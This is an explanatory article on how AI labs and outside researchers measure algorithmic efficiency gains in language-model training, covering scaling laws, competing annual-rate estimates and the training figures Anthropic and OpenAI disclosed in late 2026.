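# Algorithmic efficiency gains at frontier AI labs and their dependence on abundant compute

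## What an efficiency gain is

Algorithmic efficiency in machine learning refers to how much computation a developer needs to bring a model to a given level of performance. Researchers improve it with better model designs, training procedures and data. Most estimates suggest that the computation needed for language models falls severalfold each year, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said the cost of reaching any given level of model intelligence was falling while total spending on training was rising, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*.

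One explanation linking the two trends is that researchers find savings through experiments, which need a great deal of computation ("compute"), so the labs with the most compute find the most savings. Whether this is right depends partly on what "saving" means, because the word covers several quantities, and one can rise while another falls.

### How developers train a language model

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set them in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes a huge body of text cut into tokens (words or parts of words) and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In the interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Schulman told the podcaster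 Dwarkesh Patel that the resulting model can generate content resembling random web pages. *The sample efficiency black hole* estimates that frontier models process tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, often hundreds or thousands of times, a verifier checks each attempt, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants.

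Researchers measure the success of pretraining by the model's loss on text held out from training. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually followed, so lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss and can be read as the average number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4, both measured on the company's own code. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. Perplexity fell only from 2.7 to 2.1 between the first ChatGPT and those results, so small differences in loss can matter a great deal.

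Loss does not capture every gain in capability, though. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, drastically raised capabilities without changing the loss, as OpenAI acknowledges. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are almost level on the company's curve, although nearly three years separate them. An efficiency gain measured in loss is a gain in pretraining only. It is also hard to compare across companies, because they split text into different tokens and test on different material.

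### From scaling laws to effective compute

Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with a fractional part. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes six FLOP per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It gives a speculative figure ten times as high for o1, the OpenAI model that R1 followed.

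A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to a series of training runs in order to predict the loss of a larger one. In a simple form it reads

L(C) = E + (K / C)ᵃ

where C is the training compute and E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, since nobody can predict text perfectly. K and a are constants fitted to the data. With a = 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, ten times the compute takes about a fifth off the reducible part of the loss, and the next tenfold takes a fifth off what remains. Progress by compute alone is steady but expensive.

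A better method lowers the curve. If old methods need 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a certain loss and new methods need 2 × 10²⁴, the compute-efficiency gain is the ratio, 10²⁵ / (2 × 10²⁴) = 5, or 5x. "Method" here includes training data as well as algorithms. Epoch AI suspects that better data account for most of the measured improvement. If so, the usual phrase "algorithmic progress" is somewhat misleading.

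The lab can take that saving and train with less compute, or it can give the new methods the full 10²⁵ FLOP and reach the loss that the old methods would have reached with 5 × 10²⁵. This larger number is the run's effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the compute-efficiency gain. Separate gains also multiply, provided that they do not fix the same weakness. A data filter with a 2x gain and a training procedure with a 1.5x gain together give a 3x gain, and a lab that also quadruples its training compute raises its effective compute twelvefold. OpenAI once compared the idea to adjusting dollars for inflation, because a fixed amount of compute could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012.

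The best-known early measurement used image recognition. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, re-implemented 15 popular open-source models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier of 2012, had fallen 44-fold. Epoch AI later showed that such results depend heavily on the choice of target. Early models can reach an easy target just by using more compute, so better methods seem to matter little. If the target is so hard that early models couldn't reach it with any amount of compute they could use, nearly all the progress may be attributed to better methods. The estimated pace of progress can differ by a factor of about ten between easy and hard targets.

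A calculation by Tom Davidson in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) illustrates another difficulty for language-model companies. His numbers are invented, but he guesses that companies follow this procedure. In his example, a lab trains its 2025 flagship with 10²⁵ FLOP and its 2026 flagship, using newer methods, with 3 × 10²⁵. The lab uses the 2025 scaling curve to estimate that the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model. Dividing 10²⁶ by 3 × 10²⁵ gives an efficiency gain of about 3x. Effective compute has grown tenfold, with roughly half of that growth (on a logarithmic scale) coming from the bigger run and half from the newer methods.

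The 10²⁶ FLOP figure is an extrapolation, since nobody trains that model with 2025 methods. It is ten times larger than the largest run used to check the old curve, and any error in the curve carries over into the reported gain. The result also holds only at the scale where the lab made the comparison, because the old and new curves may not be parallel.

### Cheaper to build, cheaper to run, cheaper to buy

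All of this concerns training efficiency, the compute needed to train a model. Inference efficiency concerns the compute needed to run it, and developers can improve one at the expense of the other. Producing a token takes roughly two FLOP per parameter, so a developer who expects heavy use may choose a model half the size and train it for much longer on more text. Training then takes more compute to reach the same loss, but each answer takes about half as much.

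Some inventions directly improve only the efficiency of running a model. A language model stores data about every token it has processed and consults that data each time it produces another. Multi-query attention, a design change, lets the model's parallel attention heads share one set of this data, so the hardware fetches less from memory at each step. There is no reason to expect this to lower the model's loss. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* objected for this reason to an experiment that had judged the method by its loss and found no benefit. However, reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model to generate attempts, so more efficient inference also makes that part of training more efficient.

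Prices reflect even more factors besides efficiency. The dollar cost of a training run falls when chips get cheaper, even if the method stays the same, and the price customers pay per token also depends on competition and profit margins. To estimate efficiency gains from prices, Gundlach and colleagues, in work quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, looked only at open models to control for competition and divided out the fall in hardware prices.

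The remaining distinction is between catch-up efficiency, which is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a capability level someone has already attained, and frontier progress, which is the attainment of a new level. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) accordingly measures progress both as less compute for the same capability and as more capability for the same compute. Either measure would be enough if a new method simply shifted the whole curve of capability against compute sideways.

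Distillation most clearly shows the difference between catching up with existing models and advancing the frontier. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher, and gets much of its ability with a fraction of the compute. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's compute budget. That is a gain of more than thirtyfold only if the teacher's compute is left out, and distillation is impossible without a teacher. If the largest model in the world took 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation would let developers reproduce its abilities with far less compute, but it would not let anyone use 10²⁵ FLOP to train a better model. Rapid catch-up is therefore weak evidence of rapid progress at the frontier.

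### The argument in four claims

The case for abundant compute as the source of efficiency gains consists of three premises and a conclusion:

1. Ideas for improving efficiency are plentiful, and the compute to test them is scarce.
2. Small tests mislead, so a lab must test at considerable scale before it can trust a result.
3. Some gains appear only in large runs.
4. Therefore compute-rich labs find more gains than compute-poor ones.

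Researchers themselves tend to report that tests are scarce. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies what would happen if research labour became enormously abundant. Most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* presents the underlying argument in a sceptic's voice, saying that machine learning is empirical and nobody can work out beforehand what will succeed.

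A backlog of experiments shows a real scarcity of compute only if the experiments at the back of the queue are worth running. Another interviewee suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, in which case choosing experiments better could make up for much of the missing compute. Karthik Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers and compute also depend on each other. Researchers need compute to learn which of their ideas work, and without researchers there would be nothing worth running.

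Small tests can favour ideas that fail at large scale and reject ideas that would work there. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A researcher whom Forethought interviewed suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, might do nothing for GPT-2 although it works for GPT-3 and GPT-4. A lab will discover a false positive in its next big run, but it may never learn that it rejected a good idea. This premise would be much weaker if a careful series of small runs, with a scaling law fitted through them, could catch both errors.

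The claim about large runs concerns the methods themselves, while the claim about misleading tests concerns what researchers know about them. Even a lab that knew exactly how every method would perform could not get a saving from a small run if that saving exists only in large ones. The standard example is the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. In the experiments of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), its advantage over the older LSTM design grew with compute. A University of Chicago group surveyed past advances and concluded that the largest of them needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, as one of its members describes in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. But many useful methods do not depend on large runs. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) lists rotary positional embeddings (a way of encoding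 word order), FlashAttention (a faster way of computing a central step) and layer normalisation as advances that help even with very few resources. The claim therefore applies only to some gains, and how large a share they make up is an empirical question.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also depends on compute-rich labs using their compute for experiments. According to Epoch AI, experiments do take most of the compute spending at AI labs. Many of the most notable innovations, including scaling laws and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google. But those companies also pay the highest salaries and probably employ the strongest researchers, so we can't tell from this record how much was due to compute. Scarce compute may even help, by pushing a lab to try risky designs that a company with a vast training run at stake would avoid. DeepSeek, with far less compute, produced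 an attention design and a reinforcement learning method that Epoch AI counts as signs of great research taste.

Some forecasters assume more than the four claims require. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experimental compute as the input that drives algorithmic progress, an assumption it calls contestable.

### Finding, proving and profiting

"Compute helps" can mean three things. Compute can help a lab find a good idea by letting it run the many trials needed to produce one. It can help show that the idea works at the scale where it will be used. And it can help the lab benefit from the idea once everybody knows it.

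Testing an idea can take more compute than coming up with it, as happened with reasoning training. As Epoch AI notes, people could have had the idea while working with small models, and perhaps did. But they needed larger models to find out whether it worked. A lab with little compute may have many good ideas of this kind and no way to tell them from the bad ones.

A lab can benefit from an efficiency gain it did not discover. Suppose two labs train with 10²⁶ and 10²⁵ FLOP, and both read about a method worth 5x at any scale. Their effective compute rises to 5 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁵, and the ratio between them is still ten to one. If the method is worth 5x in the larger run but only 3x in the smaller, the ratio widens to about seventeen to one, although neither lab invented anything. One would therefore expect large efficiency gains at a compute-rich lab whether compute helps it discover methods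 or only helps it use them. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing where an idea came from and how much compute it took to test.

Causation can also run in the other direction. OpenAI observed that better algorithms let researchers run more experiments with the same time and money. A lab whose methods are five times as efficient can train a test model to the same loss with a fifth of the compute, so it can run more trials on the same chips. Some labs that run many experiments may be able to do so because their methods were already efficient.

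## How outsiders estimate the rate of efficiency progress

People outside the leading labs cannot train models with last year's methods at this year's scale, so they estimate efficiency progress from public information about each model's release date, performance and approximate training compute. Their estimates range from under 2x to about 60x a year, and much of the spread comes from differences in what researchers chose to measure.

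### Running old and new designs side by side

The most direct method is to train old and new models to the same standard and count the FLOP. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Their target was the accuracy of their own copy of AlexNet, 79.1% when a model gets five guesses per picture. For each later design they counted the compute it needed to get that far:

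compute = FLOP per image × images per pass × number of passes

AlexNet took 90 passes through the training data. EfficientNet-b0, a design from 2019, took four, and each pass needed about half as much compute. Together, these changes reduced training compute 44-fold, equivalent to halving it every 16 months, or an efficiency gain of about 1.7x a year.

This method needs no statistical model, but small choices still affect the result. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 passes, and if its training had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30x. The gain also depends on the task. For translation, Hernandez and Brown estimated a saving of 61x in only three years.

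"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" describes its estimate of a 44-fold reduction in the compute needed to match AlexNet as probably too low, because it includes only gains made after AlexNet. AlexNet itself may have saved an enormous amount of compute compared with scaling up earlier methods, but nobody ran that comparison. A similar comparison for large language models would be far more expensive, so later researchers mostly fitted curves to published results.

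### A scaling law with a date in it

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. For each they had the release date, the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the loss on one of three standard collections of text. They began with a scaling law that splits the loss into a part due to the model being too small and a part due to it seeing too little data. They then let both parts shrink at a steady rate as the years pass:

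L = (A / Nᵅ) e⁻ʳᵗ + (B / Dᵝ) e⁻ˢᵗ

Here t is time in years, and r and s are the rates at which better methods reduce the two parts of the loss. A, B, α and β describe the effect of size and data alone.

The annual rate follows from the fitted values. For parameters, r is 0.004 and α is 0.068, so progress is equivalent to N growing at a rate of 0.004 / 0.068, or about 0.06, a year. For data, s is 0.036 and β is 0.040, which gives 0.9. Training compute is proportional to N times D, so the two rates add up to 0.96, and e^0.96 is about 2.6x a year. The paper's main estimate, a median over many refits, is that the compute needed halves every 8.4 months. That is 2.7x a year, which people usually round to 3x. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or roughly 6.3x to 1.8x a year.

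These values imply that almost all the progress came from better use of data, but that split is uncertain. Neither r nor s alone differs significantly from zero. When one rises in a refit, the other falls, and only their combined effect stays stable. The formula also cannot distinguish better learning methods from better data.

Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies a gain of about 22,000x. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation and found no gain as large as 10,000x between actual models in their data. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years. They credited compute scaling with 60–95% of the improvement in performance and better algorithms with 5–40%.

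The most important assumption is that the quality of methods depends only on the date, so that all labs have equally good methods at any one time. Anson Ho, the paper's joint first author, has since called this clearly false in an article for Epoch AI. He cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that the resulting error can go in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. If the labs with the biggest runs also have the best methods, some of the gains from methods are attributed to compute, and the estimate of efficiency progress is too low. If small labs have the better methods, the estimate is too high. So if compute-rich labs do find the most savings, this error makes the standard estimate too low.

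*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates improvements that all developers share from those specific to one company. Shared improvements raised compute efficiency 7.5-fold over the period studied, while frontier training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. Differences in developers' own technology changed the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of up to 61. Such a large difference is hard to reconcile with a single trend based on date, but it is not evidence that the largest labs have the best methods. The paper concludes that proprietary technique matters less for holding a lead at the top than for fitting capabilities into smaller, cheaper models.

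### From benchmark scores to an annual rate

Loss on Wikipedia articles is a poor guide to whether a model can write software. Benchmarks test such skills directly, but most of them become too easy within a few years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from December 2025, gets round this by joining 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and fits

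score = σ(a(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and a sets how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because many models took several tests, the fit can link old easy tests to new hard ones. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

Training compute enters only in a separate fit:

C = k ln F + b

F is the model's training compute, k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, the researchers needed models that differ in compute but share a training recipe. They had enough data for three families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. They used this value to calculate b for every other model, and among frontier models that were not distilled, b rose by 0.297 a year. This implies that the compute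 needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, small errors in k cause large errors in the estimate. If b rises by 0.3 a year, a k of 0.20 gives 4.5x and a k of 0.12 gives 12x. The paper's estimate is 5x a year using the original Llama family alone (95% interval 2x to 10x), 4x using Llama 2 alone (1x to 10x), and 20x using Llama 3.1 alone (7x to 50x). The researchers do not know why Llama 3.1 is so different. The estimate for the whole field therefore depends largely on twelve models from one company.

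Other analyses of the same scores are inconclusive. Estimating k from all models with known compute gives 2.7x a year at the capability frontier. This is probably too low, because bigger models also tend to be newer, so some of the effect of better methods is attributed to compute. A single regression on compute and release date gives 20x, but compute and methods improved together, so their effects are hard to separate this way.

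### Following the cheapest model at each level

Aaron Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, did without a model of how compute produces capability. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used benchmarks, for models released from 2023 to 2025. The procedure has four steps:

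1. Choose a score on the index, say 30.
2. Find the first model to reach it, and then every later model that reached it with less compute than any before.
3. Plot the compute of these models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fit a straight line.
4. Repeat for every fifth point on the index and combine the slopes.

The median slope is a 16-fold fall in compute each year. An average that gives more weight to levels with more models is 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title. Slopes at individual levels range from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold.

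The 30,000x estimate shows how the method can go wrong. xAI's extremely compute-heavy Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach 45 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with far less estimated compute, but nobody had invented a tenfold efficiency gain in that week. Errors in the compute figures also push the result upwards, because the method always picks the model with the least estimated compute. A model whose compute is underestimated can therefore set the trend, while one whose compute is overestimated usually drops out of it. An early version of the analysis gave rates such as 200x because the database had wrong figures for a couple of models.

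Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that the result rested mainly on Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell to 44x, the median stayed at 16x, and Shah withdrew the objection. He still thought the method overestimates progress, because developers tune later models more heavily to benchmarks and because test questions leak into training data over time. But both agreed that 3x is too low for catch-up. For the year to September 2026, Scher forecast a 20-fold fall in the compute needed to score 65 on the index, and Shah forecast about 13-fold.

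### Why the answers differ

| Estimate | What it holds fixed | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7x | None given |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on text, 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 1.8x–6.3x |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, k from all models | Combined benchmark scale | 2.7x | 1.1x–6.5x |
| The same, k from Llama families | Combined benchmark scale | 6x | 1x–50x across families |
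| The same, single regression | Combined benchmark scale | 20x | 7x–40x |
| Scher, median | Intelligence Index, 2023–2025 | 16x | 2x–30,000x across levels |
| Scher, weighted average | Intelligence Index, 2023–2025 | 57x | As above |

Part of the gap between 3x and the higher figures arises because the estimates cover different stages of training. Ho and colleagues covered only pretraining, while benchmark scores also reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI puts the efficiency gain from early reasoning models at roughly 10x on some science and mathematics tests. However, the compute figures mostly leave out the reinforcement learning that produced those scores, so the higher estimates include its benefits but not all the compute it used. Scher believes the missing compute is under 10% for most of the models in question, though not for Grok 4.

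Reasoning models also move costs from training to use. Scher checked the trend on two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, surpassed Qwen2.5-72B seven and a half months later with about a tenth of the training compute. But it costs more to run because it writes many more tokens per answer at a similar price per token.

Estimates differ in whether they include distilled models. Scher kept them because anyone catching up can learn from existing models. The Rosetta Stone paper left them out of its main estimate to isolate what a frontier run's own compute achieves. Including them lowered its central estimate only from 6x to 5x, even though distillation ought to matter a great deal. Either distillation explains little of the gap, or outsiders can't sort the models properly because labs often don't disclose it.

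Even with perfect data, Scher's figure would measure the rate of catch-up, not of frontier progress. The lines follow developers who already know that a level of capability is achievable and often know how to achieve it. The first lab to reach that level had neither advantage.

The choice of benchmark can favour recent models too. Scher's index gives considerable weight to tasks in which a model uses tools over many steps, and hardly anyone was training models for those in 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* checks for tuning to tests by comparing capability scores based on benchmarks that labs report with scores based on benchmarks they don't. Scores from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant, while frontier models gain about 0.55 points a year. This suggests that tuning inflates the measured rate only somewhat.

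All the statistical estimates also assume that a year of progress multiplies efficiency by the same factor at every scale. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that measured gains depend on the size of the training run and on which older method they are compared with.

Publications from later in 2026 have largely reused these numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, from February, gives 2x to 6x a year, based on a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (2026), an August paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, quotes 3x to 60x. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), from October, pools the 8.4-month halving time for language models with a 2022 estimate of nine months for ImageNet and a rate of about 3x a year derived from the prices of open models. It treats the similarity of these three figures as agreement between independent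 measurements.

That agreement may be partly a coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, argues that such figures describe different things. It argues that the price of a given level of quality falls mainly because developers distil ever better large models into small ones, and that this has little to do with how efficiently anyone can train the large ones.

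### How much of it is better data

In his February 2026 article for Epoch AI, Ho gave his own best guess of 10x a year for all training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. He then asked whether algorithms could account for that rate. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10x a year the later model's methods should be about a million times as efficient. Yet the two designs are not radically different. DeepSeek-V3 splits its network into specialised parts and handles attention and word order differently, and it is hard to see how such changes add up to a factor of a million.

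Ho thinks most of the gain comes from better data, following an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge. Early developers trained on raw web pages. Developers now filter the text, choose the mixture of subjects and add material written by other models, much of it aimed at the tasks they want the new model to do well. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, and Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion. Ho adds that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains that appear only in larger runs.

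Ho isn't sure the numbers add up. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic text and still found very fast progress. Such exclusions are unreliable, but the objection has some force, and no study described here measures the contribution of data at frontier scale. Even if better data explains the gains, compute may still have been important. The usual count leaves out the compute a large model uses to write training text for a smaller one, just as it leaves out the teacher's compute in distillation.

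*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* goes further in breaking down the total. Its author allows less than 10x for all improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself. That is about 30% a year. Splitting the network into specialised parts, only some of which work on each token, contributes perhaps 2x to 3x of this, and a group of five well-known refinements less than 1.5x altogether. The essay treats the rest separately:

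- Methods that let models handle long documents are probably very important, but the author found no good way to put a number on them.
- Engineering for particular chips saves money but does not reduce the FLOP count, and it has a ceiling, since no chip can be more than fully used.
- Better data raises performance by an unknown amount.
- Reasoning, human feedback and the ability to handle images let models do new things, so a saving on an old task is the wrong measure.

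As a check, the essay uses nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600x less than the $43,000 or so it cost to train GPT-2 seven years earlier. The author suggests that this reduction could break down into 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from learning algorithms, 2.5x from engineering and 8x from data. On this breakdown, the 100x not due to hardware is equivalent to 1.9x a year, and learning algorithms alone contribute less than 1.3x a year.

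The writer, who says he has no experience training language models, guessed these factors to fit the total. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards, so the example cannot show savings that appear only in large runs. But it shows how overall efficiency can improve at a respectable rate even when the algorithms themselves improve slowly.

### The cost of finding the gains

None of these methods measures the compute that labs spent finding the savings. Hernandez and Brown list this among their main limitations, since they counted the final training run but not the compute used to develop the model. The omission especially affects their best result, EfficientNet's 44-fold gain. EfficientNet's design came partly from architecture search, in which a program tries out many possible networks. Such a search can increase a project's total compute even when it reduces the compute needed for the final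 run.

The later formulas include a model's performance, training resources and date, but nothing about experiments. If a lab cuts the compute needed to train a certain model from 3 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁵ FLOP, all these methods would record a 3x gain, whether the experiments behind it took 10²⁴ FLOP or 10²⁶. In the formula of Ho and colleagues, progress depends only on time. Research compute, the number of researchers and spending on data could each have driven it, and a faster or slower annual rate is not evidence for one of them over the others. Telling them apart would require knowing what the labs spent on experiments and which gains resulted, and most of that information is inside the companies.

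## What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind report

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published the kind of internal training figures that AI companies normally keep secret. Google DeepMind's figures are mostly older and concern small savings in training, while Google has reported much larger savings in running its models. None of the figures below includes the compute used to find the gains.

### How much compute Claude takes to train

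On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that outsiders generally overestimate the compute needed to train the company's Claude language models. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some took considerably less. These totals include reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong. McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家.

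The ceiling is two and a half times Epoch AI's speculative figure for o1, which OpenAI released in 2024. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at its peak. Averaging 40% of that speed, 25,000 H100s would need about four months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. An Epoch AI analyst estimated in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, so a run of this size would have occupied about a twentieth of them.

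The exceptions to McCandlish's "most" may be the strongest models. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong thread, pointed out that the wording is consistent with higher totals for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, and probably for Opus 5.5 too. He also suggested that the smaller Opus 4.8 may owe some of its ability to distillation from Mythos 5. If so, a total for Opus 4.8 alone would leave out what it took to train Mythos 5.

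McCandlish added that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, although it cannot see their figures and outsiders can't check the claim either. He said this while arguing for a lower legal threshold on training compute, which he expected to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. The claim is somewhat more credible because Anthropic was asking for rules that would cover more of its own models, but it also flatters the company.

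Anthropic did not disclose which new algorithms each Claude model used or how much each one contributed, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). It also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks from an outside assessment of its research by the evaluation group METR, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Readers would need those details to judge whether abundant compute helped Anthropic find its efficiency gains.

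The disclosure affects outside estimates of efficiency progress, because most of them rely on guesses about training compute. If analysts estimate that a model was trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP when its developer used 10²⁶, they underestimate its efficiency threefold. If they overestimated every model's compute by the same factor, their estimate of the annual rate of progress would still be right. But if the overestimates have grown over time, progress has been faster than estimated.

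A company with a great deal of compute would also have low training totals if it used most of that compute for experiments and for serving customers. Low totals are therefore consistent with the idea that savings come from plentiful experiments, but they are equally consistent with savings from better data or better researchers.

### Gains that loss does not register

Also on 4 December, Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining loss curve for models from Claude 1 to the latest internal ones. Faisal (2026) writes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that readers can compare the curve's shape with OpenAI's, but not its height.

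Kaplan was responding to a proposal from OpenAI that labs use loss to agree on limits for AI development. He argued that loss misses too much. To show this he compared it with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale on which Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but their AECI scores were 130, 133 and 140. The OpenAI models in Kaplan's comparison, with figures as IT之家 gives them, differ even more:

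| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four by a clear margin, but both reasoning models outperformed it. A limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

These differences are large. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's scores for o1 and o3, about 143 and 147, are close to Anthropic's, so the two scales seem similar enough for a rough comparison. At the faster rate, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 equal about a year and a half of frontier progress, with practically no change in loss.

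Kaplan attributes such gains to large-scale reinforcement learning. Whether they are also efficiency gains depends on how much compute that training took. OpenAI's models allow a rough comparison of two ways to improve on GPT-4o. More pretraining gave GPT-4.5 an extra 10 points, while reinforcement learning gave o1 an extra 15.5. If the reinforcement learning took less compute than the additional pretraining, it was more efficient. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate their relative efficiency without compute figures for both.

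Another weakness of the AECI scores is that they come from tests with different set-ups, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) points out. A model given more time or better tools will score higher, whatever its training. Only a large effect of this kind would reverse the order of GPT-4.5 and o3, but different set-ups could partly explain the three-point difference between Claude 3.5 and 3.6 Sonnet.

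Earlier generations of GPT each used roughly a hundred times as much pretraining compute as the one before, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. This fits the view that OpenAI had found a less compute-intensive way to make models more capable. Transformer gives a second reason for the decrease, a shortage of chips. Another hundredfold step would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP and at least 200,000 chips, perhaps half of the company's total, for three months. Despite its enormous computing capacity, OpenAI needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments, so it had to economise as it shifted towards reinforcement learning.

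### OpenAI's loss curve and the acceleration of 2026

Kaplan was responding to a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the log-perplexity, another name for the pretraining loss, of 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured all of them on the same held-out portion of its own code. Pachocki also forecast that further transformative capabilities would appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He did not say which capabilities, or give the training compute behind any of these losses.

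*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra and Denain (2026), fits two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. METR puts the plausible range for the acceleration at four to ten times, according to Radar Digital, and measures of capability did not accelerate as much.

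Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to "long term research and compute investments" and in smaller part to AI systems automating the work. He adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. His mention of compute is the closest any of the three labs comes to naming it as a source of its progress. But "compute investments" could mean more experiments, larger final runs or both, and larger final runs lower the loss without improving efficiency.

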